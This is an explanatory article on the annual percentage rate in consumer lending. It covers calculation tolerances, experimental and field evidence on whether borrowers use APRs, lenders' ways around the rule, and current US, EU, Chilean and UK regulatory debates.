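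An eighth of a point corresponds to only about 70 cents of charges on the $1,000 loan with 12 payments, and to one cent on a $100 loan for 30 days. The eCFR's *Determination of annual percentage rate*, a continuously updated online version of the rule, allows an error of a quarter of a point for irregular loans, such as building loans paid out in stages and loans whose payments vary with a seasonal income.

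If a mortgage lender wrongly leaves a $75 fee out of the finance charge, the law still treats the resulting APR as accurate, even if it is off by more than an eighth of a point. A lender is also not liable for an error caused by a faulty calculator or software if it took reasonable steps to check the tool, stops using it after the error is found, and notifies the CFPB. Lenders can also rely on the official rate tables, even when the tables give a rate well above the exact one, as they may for a loan with a large final payment.

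The EU directive instead requires lenders to state the APR to at least one decimal place, rounding up if the next digit is 5 or more. A rate of 3.055% becomes 3.1%, or 3.06% if the lender uses two decimals. Rounding to one decimal changes the figure by at most 0.05 percentage points, less than half the error the US rule allows.

A tolerance of this kind makes sense only if there is an exact rate to compare against. A loan has one, at least once the law has supplied assumptions for the unknowns. The assumed £1,200 limit may not match any actual customer's, but every lender that uses it correctly gets the same rate for the same terms.

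### Anyone with the contract can check

For this reason, the authorities do not need to approve the lender's software or watch the calculation. Under the eCFR text, lenders may use any tool, as long as its result matches that of the official method within the tolerance. A borrower, a competitor or a court can repeat the calculation afterwards.

A spreadsheet can calculate the APR even when a loan's interest rate changes. The CFPB gives the example of $10,000 borrowed over five years, at 10% for the first two years, 12% for the next two and 14% for the last. The monthly payments are $210.71, then $220.25, then $222.59. A borrower who enters the loan and the 60 payments in a spreadsheet and uses its internal-rate-of-return function gets a composite APR of 10.75%. Averaging the five yearly rates would give 11.6%, which is too high because the highest rates apply when the borrower owes least.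 Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, has a free online *Loan rate calculator* that works out a rate from the amount, the instalments and the fees. The central bank warns that a lender's official figure may differ if the conditions or assumptions do.

Some published rates depend on information that only the lender has. When customers can draw credit in several ways, the lender needs its own records to know which way is most common. The representative APR in a British advertisement is a forecast, because the lender must reasonably expect at least 51% of the resulting borrowers to get that rate or a lower one. An outsider cannot check this forecast from a contract, so the FCA requires firms to keep records that support it.

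To check the rate in an ordinary loan contract, the borrower needs only the contract and the published rule.

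## Does the rate help borrowers choose?

Most borrowers see the APR in an advertisement or a contract, and few are likely to check it with a spreadsheet. Those who use it to compare loans may get a cheaper one, and if enough borrowers compare loans this way, lenders may have to charge less. Journalists, comparison sites and regulators can also use the rate on borrowers' behalf. The strongest evidence is that the APR helps individual borrowers choose better, although it misleads many people who want to know which loan costs less in total. The evidence that it lowers prices is mixed. Regulators have used comparable loan data effectively, but in ways that don't depend on borrowers reading an APR.

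### What borrowers know

People are bad at working out interest rates themselves. In *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes*, Stango and Zinman (2007) analysed the answers of 4,103 American households to a 1983 survey. Interviewers asked them to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, and to guess first the total they would repay and then the interest rate this implied. A guessed total of $1,200 implied an APR of about 35%. About a fifth of households gave the add-on rate, which would be 20% for that total, and the others tended to go lower still. More than 98% guessed too low, and the median error was 25 percentage points. A colleague of the two economists later asked 37 finance students who had recently studied discounting similar questions, and they all guessed too low.

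Stating the APR spares people this calculation, but many don't know what the figure means. Sheth, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Disclosure Trade-off*, put three multiple-choice questions to 14,766 people in the UK as part of an experiment for the FCA. Each question offered three answers besides "I don't know", so someone guessing among the three would be right a third of the time. Only 18% of participants answered all three questions correctly, and 53% got no more than one right. Among those who had seen only APRs in the experiment, 38% picked the right definition of the rate, 47% knew that a loan with a higher APR can cost less if the borrower repays it sooner, and 57% knew that faster repayment usually lowers the total cost.

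American borrowers do no better. Public Citizen's *For many borrowers, Truth in Lending Act disclosures aren’t enough* describes a test of how well people understood credit card disclosures, which more than half would have failed with a pass mark of 65%. For *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) telephoned 185 people who had taken payday loans, which are small loans due in full on the borrower's next payday. Lenders typically charged $15 to $17 per $100, an APR of around 400% on a two-week loan. About half of those reached said they didn't know the APR. Of those who gave a figure, about 40% knew that it was high, but another large group put it close to 15% or 17%. They had apparently mistaken the fee for the annual rate, although the law had required the lender to show them the APR on every loan.

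### Three pairs of loans

People can use a figure well without understanding it, so Sheth and colleagues also tested whether participants could find the cheaper of two loans. The FCA wanted the results for a review of its advertising rules. Each participant saw three pairs of loans in random order, with the amount and repayment period of each loan. They said which loan they preferred and which would cost less to repay in total, and they could earn a bonus for correct answers about cost. The annex to the FCA's *Navigating the Disclosure Trade-off* (2026) lists the loans, all for £1,200.

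| Pair | Lower-APR loan | Higher-APR loan | Cheaper in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.9% and 39.9% | 12 months, £1,398.24 | 12 months, £1,432.80 | Lower APR |
| 34.9% and 1,300% | 6 months, £1,315.44 | 3 months, £1,830.24 | Lower APR |
| 600% and 1,300% | 6 months, £2,037.60 | 3 months, £1,830.24 | Higher APR |

(By the UK formula, the payments on the 29.9% and 34.9% loans imply APRs of about 33.5% and 37.5%. The difference doesn't change which loan is cheaper.)

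The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six displays, with about 2,400 to 2,500 people in each group. The table shows how each display changed the share of correct answers, in percentage points, compared with showing only the APRs. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

| Display | 29.9% and 39.9% | 34.9% and 1,300% | 600% and 1,300% |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRs only (share correct) | over 80% | over 80% | 17% |
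| APRs and total repayable | +4 | +7 | +53 |
| APRs and an explanation | – | −3 | – |
| APRs and repayment per £1 borrowed | – | −3 | +35 |
| APR for one loan, pounds for the other | −40 | −15 | +31 |

The sixth display showed the APRs, the total repayable and the monthly payment. People who saw it did no better than those who saw only the APRs and the total.

When shown only APRs, 61% of participants named the lower-APR loan as the cheaper one in every pair. Choosing the lower APR is reliable when two loans are for the same amount and run for the same time, and it also gives the right answer for the pair with APRs of 34.9% and 1,300%. It fails for the pair at 600% and 1,300%, because the 600% loan runs twice as long. Also showing the total repayable helped in all three pairs, most of all in the one where the lower-APR loan costs more. Even then, a quarter of those shown that one loan cost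 £2,037.60 and the other £1,830.24 said the first would cost less.

Teaching people about the APR did not help them choose. The explanation told participants that repayment time affects the total cost, and that the APR on a loan shorter than a year can look very high even if the total cost is fairly low. It raised by 7 percentage points the share who could define the APR. But it lowered the share of correct answers for the pair with APRs of 34.9% and 1,300%, where the high APR did come with a high cost. Some participants may have taken the explanation as a reason to disregard high APRs. Giving participants the total cost raised their scores on every pair but did not clearly improve their understanding of credit.

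### When each lender picks its own figure

In the last display, participants saw the APR of one loan and the total and monthly payments of the other. The 40-point fall is striking because both loans in that pair were for the same amount over the same 12 months. To compare 29.9% with £1,432.80, a participant had to work out one of the missing figures, and most people can't do that reliably. The share who felt confident in their answers also fell, by 10 to 23 points depending on the pair.

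The 31-point improvement in the pair with two very high APRs is probably not a sign of better comparison. The same three-month loan, at 1,300% and £1,830.24, appears in two of the pairs, and in both this display replaced its APR with sums in pounds. The share of participants who correctly named it as cheaper than the 600% loan rose by 31 points, but the share who recognised that the 34.9% loan was cheaper than it fell by 15 points. Hiding a frightening percentage seems to have made the loan look cheaper whether or not it was, and a lender free to choose which figure to show would presumably notice this.

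This is the experiment's clearest support for requiring a common measure. Participants benefited from having the same measure for both loans, even though most of them could not define the APR.

### Was the lower APR the wrong answer?

Asked which of two loans, at 600% and 1,300%, would cost less in total, only 17% of the APR-only group chose correctly, but this is weaker evidence against the APR than it seems. The 600% loan costs £207 more because it lasts six months rather than three. Someone who needed £1,200 for six months and took the three-month loan twice in a row would pay about £1,260 in interest, against £838 on the six-month loan. The APR therefore ranks the two loans correctly by their price for a given period, though not by the total the borrower will pay.

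Many people also care about the monthly payment, which was £339.60 on the 600% loan and £610.08 on the other. When shown only the APRs, 14% of participants preferred the loan with the lower total. Showing the totals raised this share by 43 percentage points, but showing both the totals and the monthly payments raised it by only 33. The researchers had not yet told the group shown both to assume they could afford the payments. Some of this group apparently saw which loan was cheaper and still wanted the one with smaller monthly payments, which may be sensible for a household short of cash.

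The experiment left out fees, so it did not test the APR's main function, which is to include them in the rate. Without fees, the APR only standardizes how the interest rate is stated. A test with fees might well show a larger benefit from the APR, since people who can't infer a rate from instalments are unlikely to manage it when there is also an arrangement fee.

Every loan was also for £1,200, which made the total repayable unusually easy to use. Totals can't show whether a £1,200 loan is better value than one for £1,500. The researchers also left out credit cards, which have no fixed total. The choices were hypothetical, so participants risked only a bonus. No group saw totals without APRs for both loans. The results therefore support Congress's decision in 1968 to pair a rate with a sum of money, but they can't show whether borrowers who had the total would choose worse without the rate.

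### What lenders charge when enforcement is weak

An experiment with fixed offers can't show how lenders respond to a disclosure rule. Stango and Zinman studied this using the real loans of households in the 1983 survey. They started from the idea that lenders can profit from customers who underestimate interest rates. Suppose a lender offers a $10,000 car loan at "either 10 percent, or 48 low monthly payments of $278". The payments imply a rate of 15%. Customers who judge rates well take the 10% loan, while those who judge them badly think the instalments are the better deal and choose to pay more. Careful shoppers don't protect the others here, because the two groups end up with different offers. The trick should stop working if the lender has to state an APR beside the instalments.

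Enforcement of the Truth in Lending Act differed between banks and finance companies, which lend without taking deposits. Officials examined banks regularly, but finance companies had more to fear from private lawsuits. Borrowers and their advocates filed more than 17,000 such suits in federal courts between 1969 and 1980. A reform that took effect in April 1981 cut the penalties and made suing harder, so finance companies could break the rules at less risk, while little changed for banks. Stango and Zinman used this difference as a test, comparing the rates households paid on car loans and other instalment loans at both kinds of lender before and after the reform.

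Households that underestimated rates the most paid interest rates about 3 to 4 percentage points higher than other households, but only on loans from finance companies after the reform. On a typical car loan, the same monthly payments bought them 6% to 8% less credit. The pattern also held within households that had several loans, so it doesn't simply reflect poorer or riskier people going to finance companies. Another change at finance companies in 1981 could in principle produce the same result if it mainly affected customers who were bad at judging rates, but it is hard to think of one.

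This is good evidence that enforced disclosure stops lenders from charging some customers more than others for the same kind of loan, but much weaker evidence that disclosure makes credit cheaper. The published version, *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2011), adds that the cost of complying with the Act seems to raise interest rates overall, which leaves the net effect unclear. *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas* (Wang and Burke, 2021) summarises the result as a wider gap under weak enforcement, with no change in the absolute prices that biased borrowers paid. On that reading, weak enforcement mainly made loans cheaper for people who were good at judging them.

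People believed that the APR strengthened competition before there was evidence for it. In 2007 Stango and Zinman pointed out that Randall Kroszner, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, had called this effect "generally believed" without citing any study of a credit market. American borrowers still overpay. *Real Effects of Search Frictions in Consumer Credit Markets*, by Argyle, Nadauld and Palmer, shows that the difficulty of shopping around affects the interest rates people accept on car loans. *Search and Negotiation with Biased Beliefs in Consumer Credit Markets*, by Berwart, Higgins and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate by Argyle, Nadauld and Palmer that the average borrower pays $488 more than necessary on a $17,000 car. Such loans all come with an APR. Borrowers might overpay by more without it, but nobody has a comparable market with no APR to measure against.

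### Dollars on the envelope

Payday borrowers have a strong reason to care about cost, and Bertrand and Morse tested whether clearer information would change their behavior. In 2008 they arranged for 77 stores of a large US lender to hand over the cash in envelopes whose design varied at random by store and day. One envelope compared the APR of a typical payday loan, 443%, with 16% on a credit card, 18% on a car loan and 10% on a subprime mortgage. Another showed that owing $300 on a payday loan costs $45 in fees for two weeks and $270 for three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card. The third showed how many times borrowers typically renew a loan before repaying it. A control group got the lender's ordinary envelope.

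Of the 6,538 borrowers asked, 1,441 agreed to take part, and the researchers followed them in the lender's records for about four months. The control group borrowed in 54% of pay periods. The envelope with dollar fees lowered this by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%. All three envelopes reduced the average amount borrowed per pay period, which was $235 in the control group.

| Envelope | Fall in amount borrowed per pay period |
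|---|---|
| Dollar fees compared | $55 |
| APRs compared | $38 |
| Number of renewals | $28 |

The differences between the envelopes are within the range of chance, so all three may work equally well, although the FCA results also suggest that dollars work better than APRs. The trial also didn't compare the APR with no APR, because every borrower, including those in the control group, had already signed forms that stated the rate. The rate on the form was evidently not enough for people who had no idea whether 443% was unusual. The APR envelope added other rates to compare it with, and this seems to have helped them.

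Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a blog post on the trial, objected that the lender had cooperated, whereas lenders facing a compulsory rule might work around it. Such a rule took effect in Texas in January 2012. It required payday lenders to give customers, before every loan, a form combining the information from all three envelopes. Wang and Burke compared lending in Texas with that in other states and found that loan volume fell by 13% in the first six months, while prices did not change. The 13% fall is reassuringly close to the trial's 11%, though the trial figure measures the chance of borrowing rather than the volume of loans.

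Direct limits on lending had a much bigger effect. Austin and Dallas capped the size of payday loans relative to income and made borrowers repay part of the principal at each renewal. Loan volume fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas. Lenders in both cities ignored the rules until enforcement began, four to six months after the rules took effect.

There is no clear evidence that borrowers found a cheaper lender in either the trial or Texas. They borrowed less, which is closer to what Paul Douglas wanted in 1960 than to the comparison shopping the final Act was meant to encourage. It is unclear whether borrowing less left them better off, because the studies that Wang and Burke review have conflicting findings on whether payday loans help or harm borrowers.

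### Chile's rule and the people it helped

Chile introduced an APR more recently, so researchers had detailed records to study. From October 2011, banks had to offer a standard contract to anyone who asked for a consumer loan below about $40,000 with a term under three years. The contract excluded add-on insurance and stated an APR, the total cost, the monthly payment and a list of fees. From July 2012, the same disclosures applied to all consumer loans. *Removing the Fine Print* (Kulkarni, Truffa and Iberti, 2018) used records of about 5.1 million loans to compare borrowers just below the $40,000 limit with those just above it.

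In the first period, borrowers just below the limit were 14.4 percentage points less likely to miss a payment, a fall of 40%. Once everyone received the disclosures, the two groups differed only in whether they had the standard contract, and the difference in missed payments was no longer statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore credit the disclosures with the improvement. This assumes that the effects of the contract and the disclosures add together, and that nothing else changed between the two periods. The result also comes from people borrowing around $40,000 in a country where the average consumer loan was $3,400.

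A second comparison, by neighbourhood, suggests that disclosure helps educated people more. Disclosure reduced missed payments by about 10 points in the most educated neighbourhoods and by 5 in the least educated. The standard contract reduced them by 10 points in the least educated neighbourhoods and had no significant effect in the most educated. People who don't study loan terms gain more from a rule that removes bad terms than from one that describes them.

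The Chilean studies reach different results on prices. Kulkarni and colleagues find that disclosure had little effect on the initial terms of loans, except for the most educated borrowers. But in another paper, the same three researchers estimate that it lowered interest rates by 1.8 percentage points, through a 10% fall in "information frictions" (Truffa, Kulkarni and Iberti, 2018). The difference is probably due in part to method. A comparison between groups of borrowers can't detect a change that lowers everyone's rate by the same amount. The larger estimate comes from an economic model of how borrowers switch banks and how banks respond. The model can include such a change, but its results depend on its assumptions. It is therefore plausible, but not settled, that disclosure strengthened price competition in Chile.

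These results don't isolate the effect of the APR, because Chilean borrowers also received the total cost, the monthly payment and the fees. Studies that tested interest-rate information more narrowly have often found little or no effect. Kulkarni and colleagues cite several credit card studies in which disclosure did not change how many people took a card and barely changed what they repaid. Those studies followed customers of particular lenders, so they would miss anyone who used the information to choose another lender. The broader Chilean disclosures may also have been more useful.

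### Use by regulators and comparison tools

Legislators use the APR to limit what lenders charge. The US Military Lending Act caps payday loans to service members and their families at 36% a year. Bertrand and Morse note that at that rate a lender can't cover its losses from unpaid loans, so the cap in effect ends payday lending to those families. The cap protects them whether or not they know what an APR is. Such a cap is workable because lenders must all calculate the rate the same way. Otherwise a lender could meet it by choosing a different way to state the price.

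Regulators can also compare loan rates for borrowers. Berwart and colleagues ran a trial with Chile's financial regulator involving 112,063 people searching for loans. Although Chile had required lenders to disclose an APR for years, 73% of participants expected a lower interest rate than the one they later got, and 75% underestimated how much banks' offers would differ. The researchers gave some participants an online tool, built from the regulator's records of 1.8 million loans, that showed the range of rates similar people had recently paid for similar loans.

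People who saw the tool were 39% more likely to negotiate with a lender and obtained interest rates about 11% lower (a rate of 20%, for example, would fall to about 17.8%). They did not apply to more banks. Knowing what others had paid, which a borrower can't learn from one bank's APR, helped them bargain. The regulator could supply this information only because it held comparable records from every bank. There is much less direct evidence on journalists and commercial comparison sites, although they also need figures that mean the same thing at each lender.

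The trial also included a simpler intervention, in which researchers asked randomly chosen participants what interest rates they expected. Those who answered then searched at 4% more institutions and got rates about 10% lower than those who weren't asked, so some borrowers may mainly need a prompt to think about the rate before they sign.

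## How has the rate been avoided, extended or withdrawn?

When borrowers choose loans by APR, lenders have a reason to keep it low. They can do this by cutting the price, but also by moving a charge outside the legal definition or designing a product that the rule does not cover. Legislators and regulators have responded by widening the definition, capping the charges it leaves out and, for credit cards, abolishing a second rate that confused people.

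### Costs outside the definition

In 2009 First Premier Bank of South Dakota sold a credit card with an APR of 9.9%, a credit limit of $250 and first-year fees of at least $256. The APR on a US credit card leaves out such fees, so 9.9% was correct. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 capped a card's first-year fees at 25% of the credit limit but did not add them to the APR. First Premier then offered a card with a $300 limit, a $75 annual fee (exactly 25%) and an APR of 79.9%. The new card was still expensive, but the APR, which borrowers use to compare cards, now included far more of its cost.

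A shop can go further and put the whole cost of credit into the price of the goods, as Senator Bennett had warned. The Federal Reserve expected this, and its first version of Regulation Z covered any purchase payable in more than four instalments, even if the seller called the credit free. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1973, because sellers could otherwise escape the Act by hiding the charge in the price. The case concerned Leila Mourning, who had bought magazine subscriptions for $3.95 down and $3.95 a month for 30 months, under a contract that gave neither the total nor any charge for credit. The rule makes the seller state the total, but if the goods have no separate cash price, nobody outside the company knows how much of that total pays for credit.

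Car sellers often have two prices. Suppose a $20,000 car comes with either 0% finance over 36 months or $2,000 off for buyers who bring their own money. A buyer who takes the finance pays $555.56 a month for a car that others can buy for $18,000. Measured against that cash price, the US method gives a rate of about 7%. The contract lists the rate as 0%, and a federal appeals court held in *Virachack v. University Ford* (2005) that a rebate given up in this way is not a finance charge. The disclosed rate can still leave out the lost rebate, so buyers have to ask for the cash price and work out the rate themselves.

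Limits on interest rates make it more attractive to move charges out of the rate. Melzer and Schroeder (2017), in *Loan Contracting in the Presence of Usury Limits*, studied American car loans to risky borrowers in states where the legal cap was low enough to matter. Dealers there financed more of the sales themselves and charged more for the cars. The caps had little effect on who got a loan. Their main effect was to move the charge for risk from the interest rate, where a borrower could compare it, to the price of the car.

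### Lawsuits over small errors

The original Truth in Lending Act let a borrower sue without proving any loss. A lender that made a disclosure error owed twice the finance charge, with a minimum of $100 and a maximum of $1,000, plus the borrower's legal fees. This gave lawyers a reason to look for errors, and the rules led to many. The Federal Reserve's staff wrote hundreds of letters explaining how to apply the rules. Lenders protected themselves by disclosing more, which made the forms longer and created more chances for error.

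In *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Milhollin* (1980), the Supreme Court considered whether the front of a credit form had to say if the lender would refund unearned interest when a borrower defaulted and the lender demanded the whole debt at once. The Court accepted the Federal Reserve staff's view that the form usually did not have to say this. It observed that "meaningful disclosure does not mean more disclosure", since a borrower can absorb only so much information.

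Congress simplified the Act the same year. The reform cut the number of required items and made lenders group them apart from the rest of the contract. It limited the automatic penalties to errors in the more important items, and it had the Federal Reserve publish model forms that protected lenders who used them properly. Stango and Zinman found that the reform also let finance companies charge more to borrowers who were bad at judging interest rates. Some of the lawsuits had been a nuisance, but the threat of them had evidently discouraged this practice.

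The problem returned with mortgages, where a borrower who proves a serious disclosure error can sometimes cancel the loan. In 1994 a federal appeals court allowed a Florida borrower, Martha Rodash, to cancel hers, partly because her lender had left a $22 courier fee and a state tax out of the finance charge. Lenders feared that thousands of others would do the same. In 1995 Congress decided that a mortgage disclosure would count as accurate if it understated the finance charge by no more than $100, so a lender today can leave out a $75 fee without legal consequences.

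### A card rate that nobody understood

For decades, American credit card statements showed both the ordinary annual interest rate and an "effective APR", which also included that month's other finance charges, such as the fee for withdrawing cash. Suppose a customer with an interest rate of 18% withdrew $200 and paid a $10 fee and $3 of interest in the first month. The charges were 6.5% of the debt for that month, so the effective APR was 78%. If the customer still owed $200 the next month, the only charge was interest, and the effective APR fell to 18%.

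Consumer groups defended the effective APR because it was the only rate that included fees. Card companies replied that it annualised a charge the customer paid once. Both points were correct, so the Federal Reserve tested statements on card users, trying new explanations and new labels such as "fee-inclusive APR". Most participants still did not understand the figure, and showing it made them worse at finding the actual interest rate on cash advances.

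The Federal Reserve dropped the effective APR in its December 2008 rule. Statements now list fees and interest separately in dollars, for the month and the year to date. The change was probably right for a monthly statement. The customer had already taken the cash by the time they saw the 78%, so the figure could at best discourage the next withdrawal. The tests are weaker evidence about a fee-inclusive rate in an advertisement, where people can still choose another card. The FCA's experiment also showed that people can use a rate they can't define.

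### When the rate decides what is legal

In the Military Lending Act of 2006, Congress capped loans to service members at 36%, using a broader measure than the ordinary APR. The Military APR also counts credit insurance and add-on products sold with the loan, and it counts most application fees even if the lender charges them to every applicant. If a lender charges 30% interest on $1,000 over 12 months and takes a $50 application fee from every applicant, the ordinary APR is 30% but the Military APR is about 40%. The lender therefore can't legally make that loan to a service member.

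The first weakness to appear was the narrow range of products covered. The Department of Defense originally capped rates on payday loans only up to $2,000 and 91 days, so lenders could avoid the cap by offering slightly larger or longer loans, or a credit line. In 2015 the department extended the cap to nearly all consumer credit except mortgages and loans secured by the car or other goods they are used to buy.

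A legal limit can make a small difference in the rate matter a great deal. Loans at 35.9% and 36.1% cost a borrower almost the same, but if the borrower is a service member, the second loan exceeds the 36% limit and the contract is void. To meet that limit, the $45 fee on a typical two-week payday loan of $300 would have to fall to $4.14. Lenders therefore have a strong reason to dispute whether a charge belongs in the calculation, and regulators need a definition that will hold up in those disputes.

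Using a published rate as a legal trigger can also make the rate harder to improve. The US mortgage APR leaves out many unavoidable costs, including title insurance and appraisals. The Federal Reserve and the housing department told Congress in 1998 that the rate should include whatever a borrower has to pay to get the loan. The Federal Reserve proposed such a rate in 2009, as did the CFPB in 2012. By then, the APR also helped to decide which mortgages counted as high-cost and fell under stricter federal and state rules. Adding fees to the APR would have pushed loans over the legal thresholds even if lenders had not raised their prices. Officials considered a separate "transaction coverage rate" for the legal tests, which would have left them free to correct the rate that borrowers see. The CFPB adopted neither change in its 2013 rules.

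In Britain, an APR of 100% or more helps to define which short-term loans are subject to the FCA's price cap, but the cap is set mostly in pounds and in percent per day. A lawful 30-day loan can therefore have an APR of about 1,270%. Regulators can also use the APR without setting a fixed limit. *FCA vows to keep pressure on premium finance APRs* (McGee, 2026) reported that the FCA would keep pressing firms to lower their rates on credit for insurance premiums. Firms under this kind of pressure have no threshold to stay just below, but borrowers don't gain a right they can enforce.

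### A rate that rests on a sales forecast

Small businesses can borrow against future sales. A financier might advance $50,000 in return for 10% of the business's sales until the business has paid $60,000. The cost is $10,000 however long repayment takes, but nobody can calculate an annual rate without knowing future sales. The table gives the US rate for this contract, assuming monthly payments.

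| Monthly sales | Monthly payment | Months to repay | APR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5,000 | 12 | about 35% |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | 6 | about 66% |
| $150,000 | $15,000 | 4 | about 93% |

The rate rises when the business does well, because the business then pays the same $10,000 for a shorter loan. A financier can therefore advertise a lower rate by forecasting poor sales.

California and New York require an estimated APR anyway. California's rules took effect in December 2022 and cover financing of up to $500,000. New York's took effect in August 2023 and cover financing of up to $2.5 million. Under the standard method in both states, the financier projects a business's sales from its past sales over a period of 4 to 12 months. The financier may use its own forecast instead, but must then compare its estimates with the rates businesses actually paid.

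Financiers object that the estimated APR is falsely precise, and that an advance with no fixed term is a purchase of future income, not a loan. The Small Business Finance Association, a trade body, sued California, arguing that the state was forcing its members to make misleading statements. A federal court ruled for the state in December 2023. California had planned to let the APR requirement lapse at the start of 2024, but made it permanent. Since January 2026, the state has also required financiers to repeat the APR when they quote another measure of price after making an offer. Utah, Virginia, Georgia and Florida require the cost in dollars but not an APR.

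The objection about precision has some force. An owner who reads "66%" may not realise that a good summer would make it 93%. But two financiers who both use the historical method will start from the same sales record, so their offers are roughly comparable even if the forecast turns out wrong. This works only if the law controls how financiers forecast sales, because otherwise the one with the most pessimistic forecast would show the lowest rate.

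### Credit with an APR of zero

Buy-now-pay-later companies let shoppers split a bill into a few interest-free payments. American plans typically have four, but the rule that the Supreme Court upheld in Mourning v. Family Publications Service covers interest-free credit only if it is repaid in five or more. In May 2024 the CFPB issued an interpretive rule that applied some of the credit card rules to these lenders, but it withdrew the rule a year later.

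In Europe, the 2008 directive left out interest-free credit and loans below €200. The 2023 directive covers both, but sellers that give their own customers up to 50 days (14 for large online sellers) to pay without interest can remain exempt. In Britain, the FCA's *Regulation of Deferred Payment Credit (unregulated Buy Now Pay Later)* (2026) sets out final rules that have applied since 15 July. According to A&O Shearman's *Buy now, pay later*, the British buy-now-pay-later market grew from £60 million in 2017 to more than £13 billion in 2024.

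The APR adds little for these loans because it is usually zero. Shops pay the lender for each sale, customers pay a fee only if they are late, and the EU rate is calculated as if everyone pays on time. If a shopper pays a €25 instalment two weeks late and owes a €7 late fee, the fee is 28% of the instalment for a fortnight, or 730% a year by the American method, but the official rate is still 0%. Other parts of the new rules, such as checks on whether the customer can afford the credit, probably matter more than the rate.

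### The British rate that half the customers may not get

A British lender that sets its price according to each customer's credit record can't advertise a single APR that is true for every customer, so it advertises a representative APR under the 51% rule. Until 2010 the threshold was 66% and the figure was called the "typical" APR. The government lowered the threshold to comply with the EU's 2008 directive.

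Up to 49% of borrowers may therefore pay more than the advertised rate, and the share of applicants offered a higher rate can be larger still, because the FCA's definition counts only the credit agreements that people enter into. Suppose a lender approves 100 people, offering 10% to 40 of them and 20% to the other 60. If all 40 accept the lower rate and 22 of the other 60 decline, 40 of the 78 resulting agreements (51.3%) are at 10%. A lender that expects this may advertise 10%, although it offered that rate to only 40% of the people it approved.

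Applicants often learn their own rate only after a full application, which leaves a mark on their credit file that other lenders can see. A preliminary "soft" search, which other lenders can't see, usually shows whether the lender will accept them but not at what rate. In the FCA's 2024 survey, 2 million of the 15.3 million adults who had applied for credit in the previous two years said that at least one offer had a completely unreasonable price or terms. Of those 2 million, 41% declined the offer, and 17% shopped around and found a better one. Among those in the group who could say how the offered rate compared with the advertised one, 80% said it was higher. These percentages cover only dissatisfied applicants, so they don't show how often applicants in general get a worse rate than the advertised one.

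In 2022 the consumer website MoneySavingExpert proposed restoring the 66% threshold, limiting how far a customer's rate could exceed the advertised one, and making lenders quote a personal rate after a soft search. The research firm Fairer Finance also supports 66%. The FCA doubts that a 66% threshold would solve the problem, and its own example supports that doubt. In the example, a card issuer charges 70% of its customers a rate of 29% and the other 30% a rate of 49%. The table shows the rate this issuer would have to advertise under different rules, and does the same for a second issuer with fewer customers at the lower rate.

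| Rule | 70% pay 29%, 30% pay 49% | 55% pay 29%, 45% pay 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% threshold | 29% | 29% |
| 66% threshold | 29% | 49% |
| 51% threshold and a stated maximum | 29%, maximum 49% | 29%, maximum 49% |
| Every rate with its share of customers | 29% (70%), 49% (30%) | 29% (55%), 49% (45%) |

Raising the threshold would change nothing for the first issuer. The FCA suggested that the simplest fix might be to keep the 51% threshold and add the highest rate. Showing the highest rate would warn every customer, but it would not distinguish a lender that charges that rate to one customer in a hundred from one that charges it to half. Also stating the share of customers charged each rate would show the difference, but would add text to a small advertisement.

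### Lenders who want to keep the rate

American bankers and retailers opposed an annual rate in the 1960s, but British banks now mostly want to keep it. UK Finance (2026), their trade body, told the FCA that its members almost unanimously supported a compulsory representative APR. They regard it as well known, if not well understood, and worry that if firms could choose their own measures, some competitors would pick whichever made their product look cheap, such as a weekly cost for a loan repaid monthly. Most members would also like permission to add figures in pounds.

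The members were much less keen on changing the threshold. They agreed that the 51% threshold does little to help customers, but said that raising it to 66% would do little more and might reduce access to credit. They were also unenthusiastic about the other options, including the stated maximum. They preferred to develop tools that give customers a personal rate before they apply. Such tools would be the best option for people who use them, but they don't help people decide which lenders to approach.

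In its *Response to CP26/15*, the charity Centre for Responsible Credit asks the FCA to keep the 51% rule and also make lenders state the maximum APR. So consumer advocates are divided over 66%, and this charity disagrees with the banks most clearly about the maximum. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles complaints against financial firms, did not choose a threshold, but it reported that complaints frequently come from people who had expected a particular APR, which fits the case for some kind of warning.

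Community lenders have a different complaint. Responsible Finance's *Rethinking financial promotions* (2026) argues that a high APR can damage a lender's reputation with investors and hide how affordable its loans are. The complaint is reasonable, as Bennett's car battery showed. But if these lenders could drop the rate, expensive commercial lenders could too, unless the FCA found a workable way to tell the two apart. Adding a figure in pounds alongside the rate would address much of the concern without that risk.

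The two sides also disagree about when an advertisement needs an APR. The FCA's rules require one if the advertisement suggests that people with poor credit can borrow, compares the product favourably with others, or offers an incentive to apply. Words like "best rates" are enough to trigger the requirement, as is the lender's name in some cases. A firm that includes an APR when none is required must also give a full representative example, with the amount, the duration, the total payable and several other items. The rule therefore penalises firms for giving more information than they have to. UK Finance says that firms often word their promotions to avoid the triggers. They can do this without misstating a rate, by saying very little about credit.

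Most UK Finance members would replace the triggers with general principles, although a sizeable minority wants to reform and keep them so that customers can compare offers. The principles would come from the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since July 2023 that requires firms to help customers understand what they are buying. The Centre for Responsible Credit replies that such principles are already failing to prevent harm. The non-profit FIMC's *FCA consultation CP26/15 CONC 3* also warns against relying too much on the Duty, partly because specific rules give firms more certainty. The Ombudsman says detailed rules have sometimes given it and the firms a clearer standard for deciding complaints. A general duty that forbids misleading advertisements would not by itself make honest lenders choose the same figure.

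There is more agreement that the representative example works badly. Listeners remember little of it from radio advertisements, and research by the industry body Radiocentre suggested that they could recall three or four times as much with a simpler version. UK Finance wants to abolish the compulsory example. Its members complain in particular about the assumed credit limit of £1,200, which customers can mistake for the most they can borrow.

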